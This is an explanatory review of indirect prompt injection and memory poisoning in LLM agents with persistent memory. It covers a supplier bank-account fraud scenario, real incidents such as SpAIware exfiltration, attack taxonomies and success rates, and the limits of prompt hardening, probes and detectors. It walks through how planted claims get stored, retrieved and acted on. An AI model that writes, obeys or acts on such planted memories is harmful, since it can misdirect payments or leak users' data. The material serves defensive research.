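# Limits of defences against indirect prompt injection in LLM agents with persistent memory

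## How an agent's memory works and how a false claim enters it

An LLM agent is software built around a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text in response to text. The software uses the model's output to run tools, such as a web search, an email client or a payment service, so that the agent can carry out tasks. Many agents also have persistent memory, which is text or records that the agent saves in one session and can retrieve in later ones. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time (its context window) and by itself retains nothing after a session ends. Memory lets an assistant keep track of a user's preferences, contacts and unfinished work from week to week.

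Agents often read material that their users did not write, such as web pages, emails, shared documents and tool results. An attacker who controls some of that material can use it to steer the agent without sending it a message, which is called indirect prompt injection. If the agent has no memory, the attack ends with the session. An agent with memory may save what the attacker wrote and act on it weeks later, when the original material is no longer in the context window and the user has forgotten about it.

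Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) gave the first academic account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that feeding fetched text to a model blurs the line between data and instructions, so a sentence on a web page can redirect the model much as a user's request can. They also tested the attack on memory, which few products had at the time. They gave a GPT-4 chat application a simple store of named notes, then exposed it to injected text that led the model to save part of the attack as a note. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. The model then followed the injection again and answered in a pirate accent, which stood in for whatever behaviour an attacker might want.

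### The cycle of writing and retrieving

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with memory as running in a cycle. Before each session, the memory system looks up material relevant to the new request. The agent then does the task, and afterwards the memory system saves what it will keep. In this set-up, every session starts with a fresh context window, so an old session can influence the model's reasoning in a new one only through memory.

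Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, put the cycle into two equations. Writing looks like this:

M' = M ∪ W(U, M)

M is the set of memories the agent holds when the session begins. U is the session's input, a pair (q, d) in which q is the user's request and d is any content that comes with it, such as a document or a web page. W is the writing mechanism, which takes the input and the existing memories and returns a set of new memories, possibly empty. M' is the resulting store, the union (∪) of the old and new memories.

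In a later session the agent answers:

y = G(U', R(U', M'))

Here U' is the new input, and R is the retrieval mechanism, which selects memories from M' to give to the model. G is the model's generation of a response, and y is the output, either a message to the user or a tool call.

W takes q and d together and returns plain memories. Unless the system attaches a provenance label (a record of the channel a memory came from), nothing in M' shows whether a statement came from the user or from a stranger's web page. The second equation does not include the original d, so anyone who wants to check the source when the agent acts would have to find it again.

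The union sign is a simplification, because real systems also merge, rewrite and delete entries. Yang and colleagues allow for this by treating the write step as any sequence of operations that takes the store from one state to the next.

### Who writes the memories

In one common design, the model saves memories itself by calling a memory tool during a conversation. ChatGPT has had such a tool, named "bio". In the other common design, used by the open-source system Mem0, a separate memory manager, usually a second model, extracts statements worth keeping from the conversation. ChatGPT now has elements of both. Alongside its saved memories, it has a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming", which curates memories from the chat history and whose first version dates from April 2025. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can draw on past chats, files, and content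 from connected apps, among other sources, depending on plan and region. The connected apps include Gmail, where anyone who knows a user's address can put text into their inbox.

A separate memory manager may or may not see the attacker's text, so we learn rather little about an agent's exposure from knowing that it uses one. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, the manager received only the user's request and the agent's reply, so a false claim had to appear in the reply before it could enter memory. Yang and colleagues gave the memory system a record of the whole session, including tool results, so it also received the attacker's text.

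Designs also differ in what sets off a write. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four triggers:

- An explicit instruction to remember something, which the agent carries out as worded.
- A standing rule in the system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions to the model), for instance to save whatever seems relevant or important.
- Compaction: when the context window fills up or the session ends, the system condenses the history into a summary and keeps that.
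- The completion of a task, which some agents turn into a reusable procedure for next time.

An agent can save memories without an explicit instruction. The model then decides what to keep, usually by criteria as loose as "relevant", and a false claim that looks useful can meet them as easily as a true one.

### How memories come back

Retrieval by semantic similarity is the usual method for large stores. It relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree:

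cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths as vectors, so only their directions affect the score. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. A request at (3, 4) and a memory at (4, 3) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, a close match. A memory at (4, −3) scores (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0, which indicates no similarity. The system scores every memory against the request and passes the K highest-scoring ones to the model. Pulipaka and colleagues tried K = 5 and K = 15 on stores of 40 to 60 memories. They set no minimum score, so the model always received five or fifteen memories, even when none were relevant to the request.

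Another method gives the request and the stored memories to a model, which selects the memories it rates useful. The simplest method, and the most widespread according to Pulipaka and colleagues, places every memory in the context window every time. A false claim in such a store is therefore in the model's context in every session, whatever the user asks about.

Some memory systems add more processing between the store and the model, which can greatly affect what the model receives. Yang and colleagues compared five such systems. A-MEM keeps linked notes, Graphiti a graph of entities and their relations, Letta a hierarchy of memory levels, Mem0 a list of extracted facts, and Memora facts linked to the episodes they came from. All five could be poisoned, though to very different degrees. In one Graphiti run that the researchers inspected, the store held the attacker's text word for word, but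 the relation facts retrieved for the query omitted it. Memora can do the opposite, because retrieving a fact may also bring back the whole episode it came from. A planted text can therefore stay in memory without having any effect, and an investigator who searches only the store cannot tell whether the text ever reached the model.

### The supplier's bank account

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a supplier's delivery terms. The agent opens a web page that an attacker controls. The page includes a false claim that the supplier's bank account has changed and that the new number ends in 4471. The agent saves this claim to its memory. Three weeks later, the user gives the agent an invoice from the supplier and asks it to pay. The agent retrieves the claim, fills in the new account number, and sends the money to the attacker.

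In the notation, q is the question about delivery terms and d is the web page. W returns one memory about the account, which is added to the store. U' is the request to pay, made three weeks later. R(U', M') includes the memory, and y is a payment. A consequential action is one with effects outside the conversation, such as making a payment, changing a setting or sending data out.

None of the retrieval methods offers much protection here. A request to pay a supplier's invoice is close in meaning to a note about that supplier's bank details, and a competent selecting model should choose the note, because the user would want it used if it were true. The final session also looks normal, since the user and the invoice are genuine and the memory is relevant.

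Yang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an email falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory that acts on this may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the forwarding as a user preference and apply it to every later invoice.

### The instruction and the claim it leaves behind

The attacker in the supplier case has two ways to get the claim stored, and they leave different evidence.

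The web page could carry an instruction payload, meaning injected text that directs the model to do something. Here it would be a line, perhaps hidden from human readers, that tells the assistant to save the new account number to memory. Pulipaka and colleagues write the payload as P(m), an instruction pattern P wrapped around a target memory m, and the same P can carry many different m. The assistant stores only m, usually paraphrased, and the payload stays on the web page. The stored memory might read "Supplier's bank account changed; new number ends in 4471", which contains no trace of a command.

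Alternatively, the page could just state the falsehood. An agent with a standing rule to save important business information may well save a change of bank details unprompted. Dash and colleagues call this "policy conformant fact injection". The attacker shapes an invented fact to fit the agent's retention policy and includes no instruction at any stage. They class it as a weak-signal attack because the text has no suspicious wording to detect, unlike a strong-signal payload with phrases like "remember" or "from now on". The term "prompt injection" fits this variant less well because the text contains no instruction, but the false claim enters through the same channel.

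Either way, the result is a planted false claim, an untrue statement that an attacker has got into memory. A filter that looks for injected instructions could detect the first version of the web page but not the second. Once the claim is in the store, the filter can't detect it in either case, because the stored text contains no instruction. Some attackers do plant instructions as memories, such as a standing order to forward invoices. These are easier to detect than the false claim about the bank account because they remain recognisable as instructions in the store.

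### What the attacker can do, and what the defender wants

Pulipaka et al. and Dash et al. assume much the same attacker. The attacker controls some of the outside content the agent will read and can work out from public documentation roughly how such agents save and retrieve memories. The attacker cannot read or edit the memory store, edit any provenance labels on memories, change the system prompt, pose as the user, or take part in the later session. These limits apply only to direct access, so an agent that obeys a payload may still use its own tools to add or delete memories for the attacker. The attacker is also not limited to one page, so two websites that agree on a new account number may have the same author.

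For the attack to work, three things have to happen: the agent writes the claim, retrieves it in a later session, and acts on it. Pulipaka and colleagues express this as a product of three indicators, each equal to 1 if the step succeeds and 0 if it fails:

success = I_inj · I_ret · I_use

The attack fails if any one of these values is zero, so a defender can intervene at more than one point and need not recognise the lie. The defender may aim to detect the claim, prevent harm from it, or remove it. Detection means working out that the statement about the account is false or came from an attacker. Preventing harm does not require detection. For example, a payment tool that refuses any new account number until the user has confirmed it by telephone protects the money even if nobody identifies the memory as planted. Removing the claim can be harder than deleting one entry. Yang and colleagues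 observed that later sessions write the planted content into new entries or previously clean memories, which they call propagation. If the agent has meanwhile written a monthly summary of supplier details, that summary also contains the number ending in 4471.

A defence can meet one goal without meeting the others. For example, a detector that flags the memory the day after the payment meets the first goal but does not prevent the loss of the money.

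### Incidents in deployed products

The best-documented early case is security researcher Johann Rehberger's work on ChatGPT, described in *ChatGPT*, a post on the blog Embrace The Red. Rehberger tried three routes into the assistant's memory: a Google document opened through a connected app, an uploaded image, and web browsing. The document worked at once, and each bullet point in it became a memory. With browsing, ChatGPT would not call the memory tool after fetching the page until Rehberger chained the request to another one, for an image, and even then it worked only sometimes. Rehberger planted deliberately absurd facts, including that the user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and believed the Earth was flat, according to an excerpt in Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity*. Rehberger reported the problem in May 2024, and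 OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability.

*Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, the follow-up published on Embrace The Red in September 2024, described a planted memory that this time was an instruction. It made the ChatGPT app for macOS send everything the user typed, and every reply, to a server Rehberger controlled, in all later conversations. OpenAI blocked the route used to send the data out, but a website could still store arbitrary memories, as Rehberger noted at the time.

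Other researchers have since attacked agents' memory in similar ways. SecurityWeek's *'ZombieAgent' Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* reports that the security company Radware implanted persistent logic in ChatGPT's long-term memory. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler of Cisco describes MemoryTrap, a method of compromising the memory of the coding agent Claude Code that has since been fixed. He warns that one poisoned entry could spread to other users and to subordinate agents.

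Companies have tried to plant promotional memories in AI assistants outside the laboratory. Microsoft (2026) security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that attempted this. Typically, a company's website had a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. This is closely related to indirect prompt injection but not strictly an example of it, because the attacker's words arrive in the user's own message. An agent that trusts whatever the user sends will therefore trust them. Ready-made code for such buttons is freely available. Microsoft describes the technique as already widespread, but its figures count attempts, not successfully planted memories, and the researchers found that results varied between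 assistants and over time.

That verdict seems to conflict with what David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT firm Conscia, told IT Pro in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* He said that attackers are not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most demonstrations come from researchers. But the two accounts are mostly about different people. Every case in the Microsoft data involved a real business promoting itself, and none involved criminals. Neither account reports a theft like the one in the supplier example, but such a theft could go unrecognised. As Kasabji points out, the attack may involve no malware and no stolen password, and a company that paid the wrong account because of a three-week-old memory could easily put it down to a clerical error.

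## Attacks that make an agent store a false memory, and defences that target them

Rehberger's demonstrations showed that an outsider can write to an assistant's memory. Researchers have to run the same attack over many documents and several models to learn how often it works and how much a defence changes its success rate. Most of the figures come from four 2026 studies.

### How often the false memory gets stored

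Pulipaka and colleagues call their attack sleeper memory poisoning because the planted memory has no effect until a later request makes it relevant. They assembled 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory to plant through it. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court cases, program code and emails. In 500 pairs, the memory was about the user's preferences, beliefs or circumstances, such as preferring Pepsi to Coca-Cola (behaviour goals). In the other 200, it was about what the agent does with its tools, such as copying every backup to an outside server (action goals). All the memories used the same payload template, so an attacker would not need to write a new one for each victim.

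The targets were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Chinese models Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A trial succeeded only if a memory with the attacker's meaning ended up in the store. The table gives success rates in per cent for models that save memories with their own tool and for set-ups where a separate manager saves them.

| Model | Behaviour goals, own tool | Behaviour goals, manager | Action goals, own tool | Action goals, manager |
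|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |

A separate manager lowers every figure because the false claim has to get past two models, but the size of the reduction depends on the manager. When the researchers replayed the same conversations through five managers, the overall rate ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the manager used for the table.

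In trials on action goals where Sonnet 4.6 saved nothing to memory, it openly refused in 61% of cases and often told the user that the document contained a suspicious request. GPT-5.5 openly refused in 2% of such trials and nearly always answered the user's question without mentioning the attempt, so the user had no reason to remove the document.

The rates in the table depend on the set-up as well as the model. GPT-5.5's rate dropped when the researchers ran it in set-ups modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, which display documents and describe the memory tool differently. The researchers had reconstructed these set-ups, partly from leaked system prompts. As a check, they took attacks that had already worked and tried 25 of them on each of three live chat websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored 24 of the false memories, and Kimi stored 22. Because of this selection, the counts confirm that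 real products are vulnerable but do not estimate how often a new attack would succeed.

The choice of attack affects the measured success rate at least as much as the choice of model does. Pulipaka and colleagues also ran a simpler attack from earlier work. On behaviour goals with the model's own tool, it succeeded in 4.2% of trials on GPT-5.5 and in none on Sonnet 4.6. The better attack succeeded in 99.8% of trials on GPT-5.5, so a developer who had tested that model with only the simpler attack would have wrongly reported that the product was nearly safe.

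### What happens once the memory is in the store

Sonnet 4.6 stored so few of the action memories that the researchers would have had almost none to follow into later sessions. They therefore planted 400 memories directly in the store, paraphrased as a model would have written them, and tested separately whether the agent retrieved them and whether it used them. The later requests were split evenly between topics related and unrelated to the memory.

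When a language model chose which memories to retrieve, it returned the planted one for 90–98% of related requests and 3–18% of unrelated ones. Embedding search was far less selective for action memories, returning them for 98–99% of unrelated requests even when it fetched only five memories. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to the similar wording of requests to an agent and notes about how an agent should work, whatever their subject.

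Once the memory was in the context window, agents acted on it in 60% (Sonnet 4.6) to 89% (Gemini 3.1) of related tasks. The paper's abstract reports this range, which measures use after retrieval. In ordinary conversation on a related topic, the planted memory influenced 42% (GPT-5.4) to 85% (DeepSeek V4) of answers. For unrelated requests, the rates were 6–17% in agent tasks and 0–6% in conversation.

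The researchers suggest that a planted memory works when it passes for useful background, such as a preference or a step the company's workflow requires. The model then follows it while apparently doing just what the user asked. One comparison in their data supports this. Memories containing instructions to send out private data were among the hardest to get stored, but once they were stored, every model acted on them more often than on any other kind, in 44–67% of tasks. Models seem much less cautious about such content when they read it back as their own note than when they decide whether to store it.

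The three stages multiply, as in the product of indicators given earlier. For Kimi-K2.6 on related agent tasks, with memories carried through from real attacks, the calculation is

0.83 × 0.976 × 0.815 ≈ 0.66

The overall attack success rate is the product of the rates of storage, retrieval given storage, and use given retrieval. It was between 60% and 65% for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1. It was 3% for Sonnet 4.6, but that model resisted the attack only at the storage stage. It stored three memories in 100 attempts and acted on all three.

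### Six kinds of attack on two agents

All of those attacks told the model to save something. Dash and colleagues tested a wider range with a benchmark called MPBench, which has 3,240 attack cases. They sorted the attacks by which of the four write triggers each exploits:

- **Explicit command insertion** directs the agent to save something straight away.
- **Conditional command insertion** takes effect only when the user gives an ordinary affirmative reply, which the agent then treats as consent.
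- **Salience-driven compaction poisoning** makes a claim so prominent in the session that the automatic summary keeps it.
- **Policy-conformant fact injection** is the uninstructed falsehood described above.
- **False precedent insertion** supplies a made-up record of a past task, which the agent files as its own experience and later imitates.
- **Skill-procedure insertion** slips an extra step into a task that the agent turns into a reusable procedure.

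The agents were OpenClaw and Hermes, two personal agents with persistent memory, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "stored" is the share of attacks that got their content into memory. "Used" is the share of those memories that influenced a later session.

| Attack | Write trigger | OpenClaw: stored / used (%) | Hermes: stored / used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Instruction | 18.3 / 44.2 | 42.7 / 86.3 |
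| Conditional command | Instruction | 67.9 / 13.8 | 76.0 / 92.8 |
| Compaction poisoning | Compaction | 45.1 / 11.3 | 85.2 / 69.9 |
| Fact injection | Standing rule | 8.3 / 5.9 | 64.5 / 42.1 |
| False precedent | Standing rule | 31.7 / 11.7 | 73.3 / 35.5 |
| Skill procedure | Completed task | no such memory | 58.3 / 61.7 |

Multiplying the two figures in each cell gives the chance that an attack succeeds from start to finish. This chance is below 10% for every attack on OpenClaw and ranges from 26% to 70% on Hermes. For fact injection, the kind of attack in the supplier example, it is about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on Hermes.

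Both columns use the same model, so the gap comes from the design of the agents. Hermes saves more freely and condenses its memory at a low threshold of 2,200 characters. It also loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves a memory only if the agent searches for it. An agent that rarely reads its memory is harder to poison but also benefits less from it. Dash and colleagues point out that the design choices that expose Hermes are meant to make an agent better at long tasks.

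### Attacks that arrive by email

An email assistant can be less selective about what it stores, because much of its job is to remember what arrives. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent false information to such assistants in emails and calendar invitations. In one example, the message says that a colleague has a new email address, and the agent later sends the user's mail there. They tried 16 scenarios on five memory systems, each with four models. About 98% of the planted texts entered memory, and about 60% of the attacks changed what the agent did in response to a later, innocent request.

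The 98% is weak evidence of the models' judgement, since most of these systems save incoming material without deciding whether to keep it. The exceptions were Mem0 and ExpeL, which rework the text before saving it and sometimes lose the attacker's content. Agents using ExpeL also acted on planted memories least often, between 28% and 63% of the time depending on the model. ExpeL stores memories as examples of how earlier tasks went, and the agent gives examples less authority than facts. But agents using ExpeL followed ordinary prompt injections 92% of the time, far more often than those using the other systems.

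Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, set the attacker a harder task. The attacker may send only one email and gets no feedback. The attack succeeds only if the agent stores the false memory, does not let the user notice, and acts on the memory in a new session. Emails generated by their system, MemGhost, succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and running Sonnet 4.6.

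Those figures are for background operation, in which the agent checks the inbox on a schedule while the user is away. When the user was asking about their mail, the figures fell to 75.0% and 48.2%. Five hand-written attacks scored 0% on both models in both modes. So Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model in the sleeper study, also appeared immune here until it was tested against a stronger attack.

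An attack of this sort can do harm through repeated routine actions rather than one dramatic theft. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes a planted rule that makes the agent add the attacker's account as an attendee whenever it creates a calendar event, while still scheduling the meeting the user asked for.

### Telling the model what not to remember

The cheapest defences change the text the model receives. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four of them.

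Basic prompt hardening adds rules to the system prompt that forbid forming memories from requests found in outside content. Optimised hardening uses GEPA, an automated method for improving prompts, to refine such rules against attacks that got past earlier versions. Spotlighting marks where outside text begins and ends, labels it as untrusted, and reminds the model not to save memories from it. The fourth defence combines basic hardening with spotlighting.

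Each of these defences depends on the model following the defender's instructions over the attacker's. In one case where spotlighting worked, Kimi-K2.6 wrote in its reasoning trace that the document was untrusted and that the user had not confirmed its content, so it saved nothing.

The researchers tested each defence against the original attack and then against a version adapted to that defence. The table shows storage rates (%) for behaviour goals when the model uses its own memory tool. Each arrow points from the rate under the original attack to the rate under the adapted one.

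| Model | No defence | Basic hardening | Optimised hardening | Spotlighting | Basic hardening and spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 → 93.2 | 0 → 2.6 | 69.6 → 84.0 | 16.0 → 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 → 90.4 | 1.2 → 15.2 | 4.6 → 4.8 | 1.8 → 2.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 → 6.6 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 88.6 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 → 98.8 | 6.2 → 64.6 | 4.8 → 3.2 | 3.4 → 3.0 |
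| DeepSeek V4 | 96.2 | 89.4 → 96.6 | 0.4 → 25.2 | 78.8 → 67.4 | 68.2 → 56.4 |

Adding a few rules worked very well for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, and was enough to cut the share of false memories that Gemini stored from 88.6% to zero. The same rules had almost no effect on the two GPT models.

Adapting the attack to optimised hardening raised its success rate from 6.2% to 64.6% on Kimi-K2.6 and from 0.4% to 25.2% on DeepSeek V4, although the defence had looked effective on every model against the original attack. Spotlighting remained effective on Kimi but gave DeepSeek little protection. Developers would therefore have to test each defence on the model they use, and test again after changing the model.

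Zero successes in 500 independent trials would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.6%. But the 500 trials in each cell shared an attack template, so they covered many documents but hardly any variety in attackers. The researchers also developed the adapted attacks against a smaller stand-in model rather than the six targets, which may be why some rates fell after adaptation. An attacker who could practise on the real target might do better.

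Pulipaka and colleagues found that both kinds of hardening still let users save a memory by asking for it directly. But if the model strictly follows rules against learning from outside text, it also can't save true and useful facts, such as a supplier's new opening hours from an email. The attacks in the table all contained an instruction to save, so they do not show whether the rules would also stop a model from saving a false statement that came without one.

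MPBench is a rough test of labelling alone, because in its email, Slack and web-browsing cases the attacker's text was already labelled as outside data and the agent had instructions to treat it as untrusted. The success rates above include those cases.

Zhang and colleagues also tried asking the agent instead to say in its reply what it checked and what it did. With GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, the share of attacks that met all three of the paper's conditions fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, down from 94.6%, but its reply now usually revealed the attack. This helps only if the user reads the reply, understands it and deletes the memory. It doesn't help when the agent checks the inbox in the background and sends the user no message. Sonnet 4.6's replies also disclosed less, and 23.2% of the attacks on it still succeeded unnoticed.

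### Scanning the document and probing the model

The defences so far leave the payload where the assistant can read it. A document scanner is a separate language model that reads outside text first and cuts out any passage it finds that is meant to make the assistant write to memory. The best scanner that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 out of 1 at locating the payload. If the scanner finds the right passage, the assistant never sees the attack, and the user can still ask about the rest of the document.

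A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes to separate documents with a payload from documents without one. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen document with a payload gets a higher score than a randomly chosen document without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best single-layer probes reached 0.93 to 0.99, depending on the model, and as few as 125 training documents were enough to pass 0.95.

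The signal is partly shared between models. A probe transferred from one model to another performed at chance level (0.48 to 0.54) with one method of aligning the two models' activations, but scored 0.74 to 0.85 with a better method. A company that rents its model through an online service usually can't see the activations, so it would depend on the provider to run the probe.

These scores measure how well a probe recognises a payload. In the training set, every bad document contained an instruction to save a memory and the good ones did not, so the probe had to learn this difference. The labels did not depend on whether a document's statements were true. The good documents included tweets and random web pages, which surely contain some falsehoods, and the probe was trained to pass them.

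The probe is trained to detect instructions, so it should raise the alarm at the attacker's payload even if the supplier's account number in it is real. If the payload contains only the sentence with the false number, the probe has no instruction to detect. The scanner has the same limitation if its task is to find text intended to cause a memory write.

### Detectors built for prompt injection

Many companies already run detectors for ordinary prompt injection and may expect them to cover memory as well. Dash and colleagues measured the recall (the share of bad items flagged) and false positive rate (the share of good items wrongly flagged) of four detectors from recent research. They also compared recall on strong-signal attacks, which have suspicious wording, with recall on weak-signal attacks, which do not. All figures are percentages.

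| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Recall, strong signal | Recall, weak signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3 | 0.3 | 51.7 | 18.3 |
| DataFilter | 23.0 | 53.3 | 28.9 | 10.7 |
| CommandSans | 52.3 | 45.0 | 68.3 | 28.3 |
| PromptArmor | 67.7 | 1.0 | 84.4 | 42.5 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.7 | 5.3 | 48.3 | 46.7 |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.0 | 8.7 | 72.8 | 43.3 |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.6 | 2.7 | 74.5 | 42.3 |

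DataFilter flagged harmless texts more than twice as often as attacks. PromptArmor, which uses a large general-purpose model to look for injections, did best, but like every other detector it missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. Training PIGuard on examples of memory poisoning helped it catch more of these attacks, though still fewer than half, and caused more false alarms.

Torres and colleagues found a larger gap of the same kind. PromptArmor, using GPT-5.4-mini, caught 85% of their attack messages when these gave orders but 6% when they politely supplied false information. DataFilter caught none of either kind.

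Zhang and colleagues tested MemGhost against defences at three points. DataSentinel, which inspects each incoming email, missed 91.6% of the attacks. AgentDoG audits the full record of what the agent did, so it can in principle detect a memory write that the user didn't request. It missed 93.5% of the attacks on OpenClaw but only 40.4% on the Claude-based agent, so its miss rate on one agent doesn't reliably predict its miss rate on another.

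The third defence, Meta-SecAlign, is a language model trained to ignore instructions in outside text. It stored 49.1% of the false memories, well below the rates for most other models in the study. Because Meta-SecAlign is a different model from the others, the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from its safety training.

A check designed for memory, such as AM-Sentry by Torres and colleagues, can work better than detectors built for other purposes. In AM-Sentry's strictest form, a language model scores every candidate memory on seven points, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour and how trustworthy its source is. This cut the share of planted texts that entered memory to an average of 15% with three of the four models tested. The fourth, the small Llama 3.1 8B, could not apply the checklist reliably and let in 77%. Adding a second screen at retrieval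 reduced the attack success rate to below 12% with the three stronger models and to 20% with Llama. The agents' answers and tool use became only slightly worse.

A simpler version of AM-Sentry, which checked only whether a memory would be useful, admitted about 97% of the attacks with GPT-5.4-mini. This is unsurprising, because a false memory such as a colleague's new email address would be very useful if it were true. The strict version remains promising, but Torres and colleagues tested it only against attackers who did not know it was there, and optimised hardening on Kimi-K2.6 also looked promising when it had been tested only against such attackers.

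### How officials and developers describe the remaining risk

Public bodies and developers no longer suggest that a future patch will eliminate prompt injection. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Programmers can block SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by keeping commands and data apart. The centre warned that prompt injection may never have a comparable fix, because a language model does not separate the two internally. It advised developers to limit what a successful attack can do, and added that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

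OpenAI took a similar position the same month in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, a post about its web browser. The company compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and said the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

Both statements concern prompt injection in general, but the researchers who attacked memory directly reach much the same conclusion about where to put the effort. Zhang and colleagues argue that filtering incoming mail is necessary but insufficient, because a message can pass every check on its sender and still contain something the agent should not remember, for instance when it comes from a co-worker's compromised account. They recommend recording where each memory came from and asking the user to confirm sensitive ones. Dash and colleagues also want agents to record each memory's origin, so that retrieval can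 demote or quarantine entries from untrusted sources.

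## Why inspecting text cannot reliably reveal a false claim

Content screening means deciding whether to store or use a text by inspecting the text alone. It cannot separate a true claim from a false one when both use the same words.

An agent might store the note "You have 15 playlists" about its user. The note is true if the user has 15 playlists and false if the user has 20, but the text is the same in both cases. A detector that receives only the text must therefore either reject the note when it is true or accept it when it is false. A larger detector or more training data would not help, because the note's truth depends on the number of playlists in the user's account, and the text contains no evidence of that number.

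Flagging the sentence at random doesn't help either. A detector that flags it with probability p wrongly flags the true note with probability p and misses the false one with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates add up to 1 whatever p is.

### A bound on the two error rates

A real screen handles many different texts, and false claims may differ from true ones in their wording or subject. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much they differ. Let T be the probability distribution of texts that make true claims, and F the distribution of texts that make false ones. For any set B of texts, T(B) is the share of true claims whose text is in B, and F(B) is the same share for false claims. TV is the largest gap between these shares that any choice of B can produce:

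TV = max over B of |F(B) − T(B)|

TV is 0 when every text occurs equally often among true and false claims, and 1 when no text occurs in both groups.

Now let B be the set of texts that a detector flags. Its false positive rate is T(B) and its miss rate is 1 − F(B), so

miss rate + false positive rate = 1 − [F(B) − T(B)]

miss rate + false positive rate ≥ 1 − TV

The second line follows because the gap in brackets cannot be larger than TV. The lecture notes *6.S951 Modern Mathematical Statistics Fall 2024* (Bates and Tecchio, 2024) also prove that the best possible detector reaches this limit. That detector flags any text that is more probable under F than under T.

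One of their examples has three possible observations, which could stand for notes in a vague, an ordinary and a detailed style. Suppose 10% of true claims are vague, 60% ordinary and 30% detailed, while the shares for false claims are 30%, 60% and 10%. TV is then 0.2, so any detector's false positive rate and miss rate add up to at least 0.8. A detector that flags only the vague notes reaches this minimum, with rates of 10% and 70%.

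If the screen for the playlist note serves many users, some of whom really do have 15 playlists, an attacker who picks plausible numbers and words the notes as the assistant would can make F almost the same as T. TV is then close to 0, and the screen does little better than a coin toss. If the screen had access to this user's actual count, say 20, it could reject every note about them that gave the number as 15. But that information has to come from outside the text, for example from the user's account, and Karunanidhi (2026) points out in *Utility Under Attack* that a screen that already had the answer would leave little need for the memory.

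### When the bound rules out very little

If TV is close to 1, the bound allows a nearly perfect detector. This can happen when attackers write badly, or when a claim contradicts something the detector learned in training. For example, Rehberger planted false memories in ChatGPT, including that the user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix. A language model can flag these as implausible without access to the user's records. False claims about private, recent or local facts, such as account numbers, deadlines and colleagues' addresses, are the hardest to detect because a model's general knowledge doesn't cover them.

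A detector can also use the subject of a claim. Suppose one true memory in 1,000 reports a change of bank details, while every attack does. A rule that flags all such reports would miss no attacks and have a false positive rate of 0.1%. However, it would flag every true report of a supplier changing banks, because it cannot separate true reports from false ones. The rule is still useful for finding claims that would be expensive if false, but someone then has to check them against another source.

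The attacker chooses the false texts and can therefore reduce TV. Bad writing used to be a common sign of fraud, but language models have largely removed that sign. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) examines defences for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, including filters based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. When a model had written the false passages, perplexity distinguished them from clean text worse than guessing would. Reversing the test to flag unusually predictable text would also flag many of an agent's genuine memories, because a model writes or paraphrases most of them.

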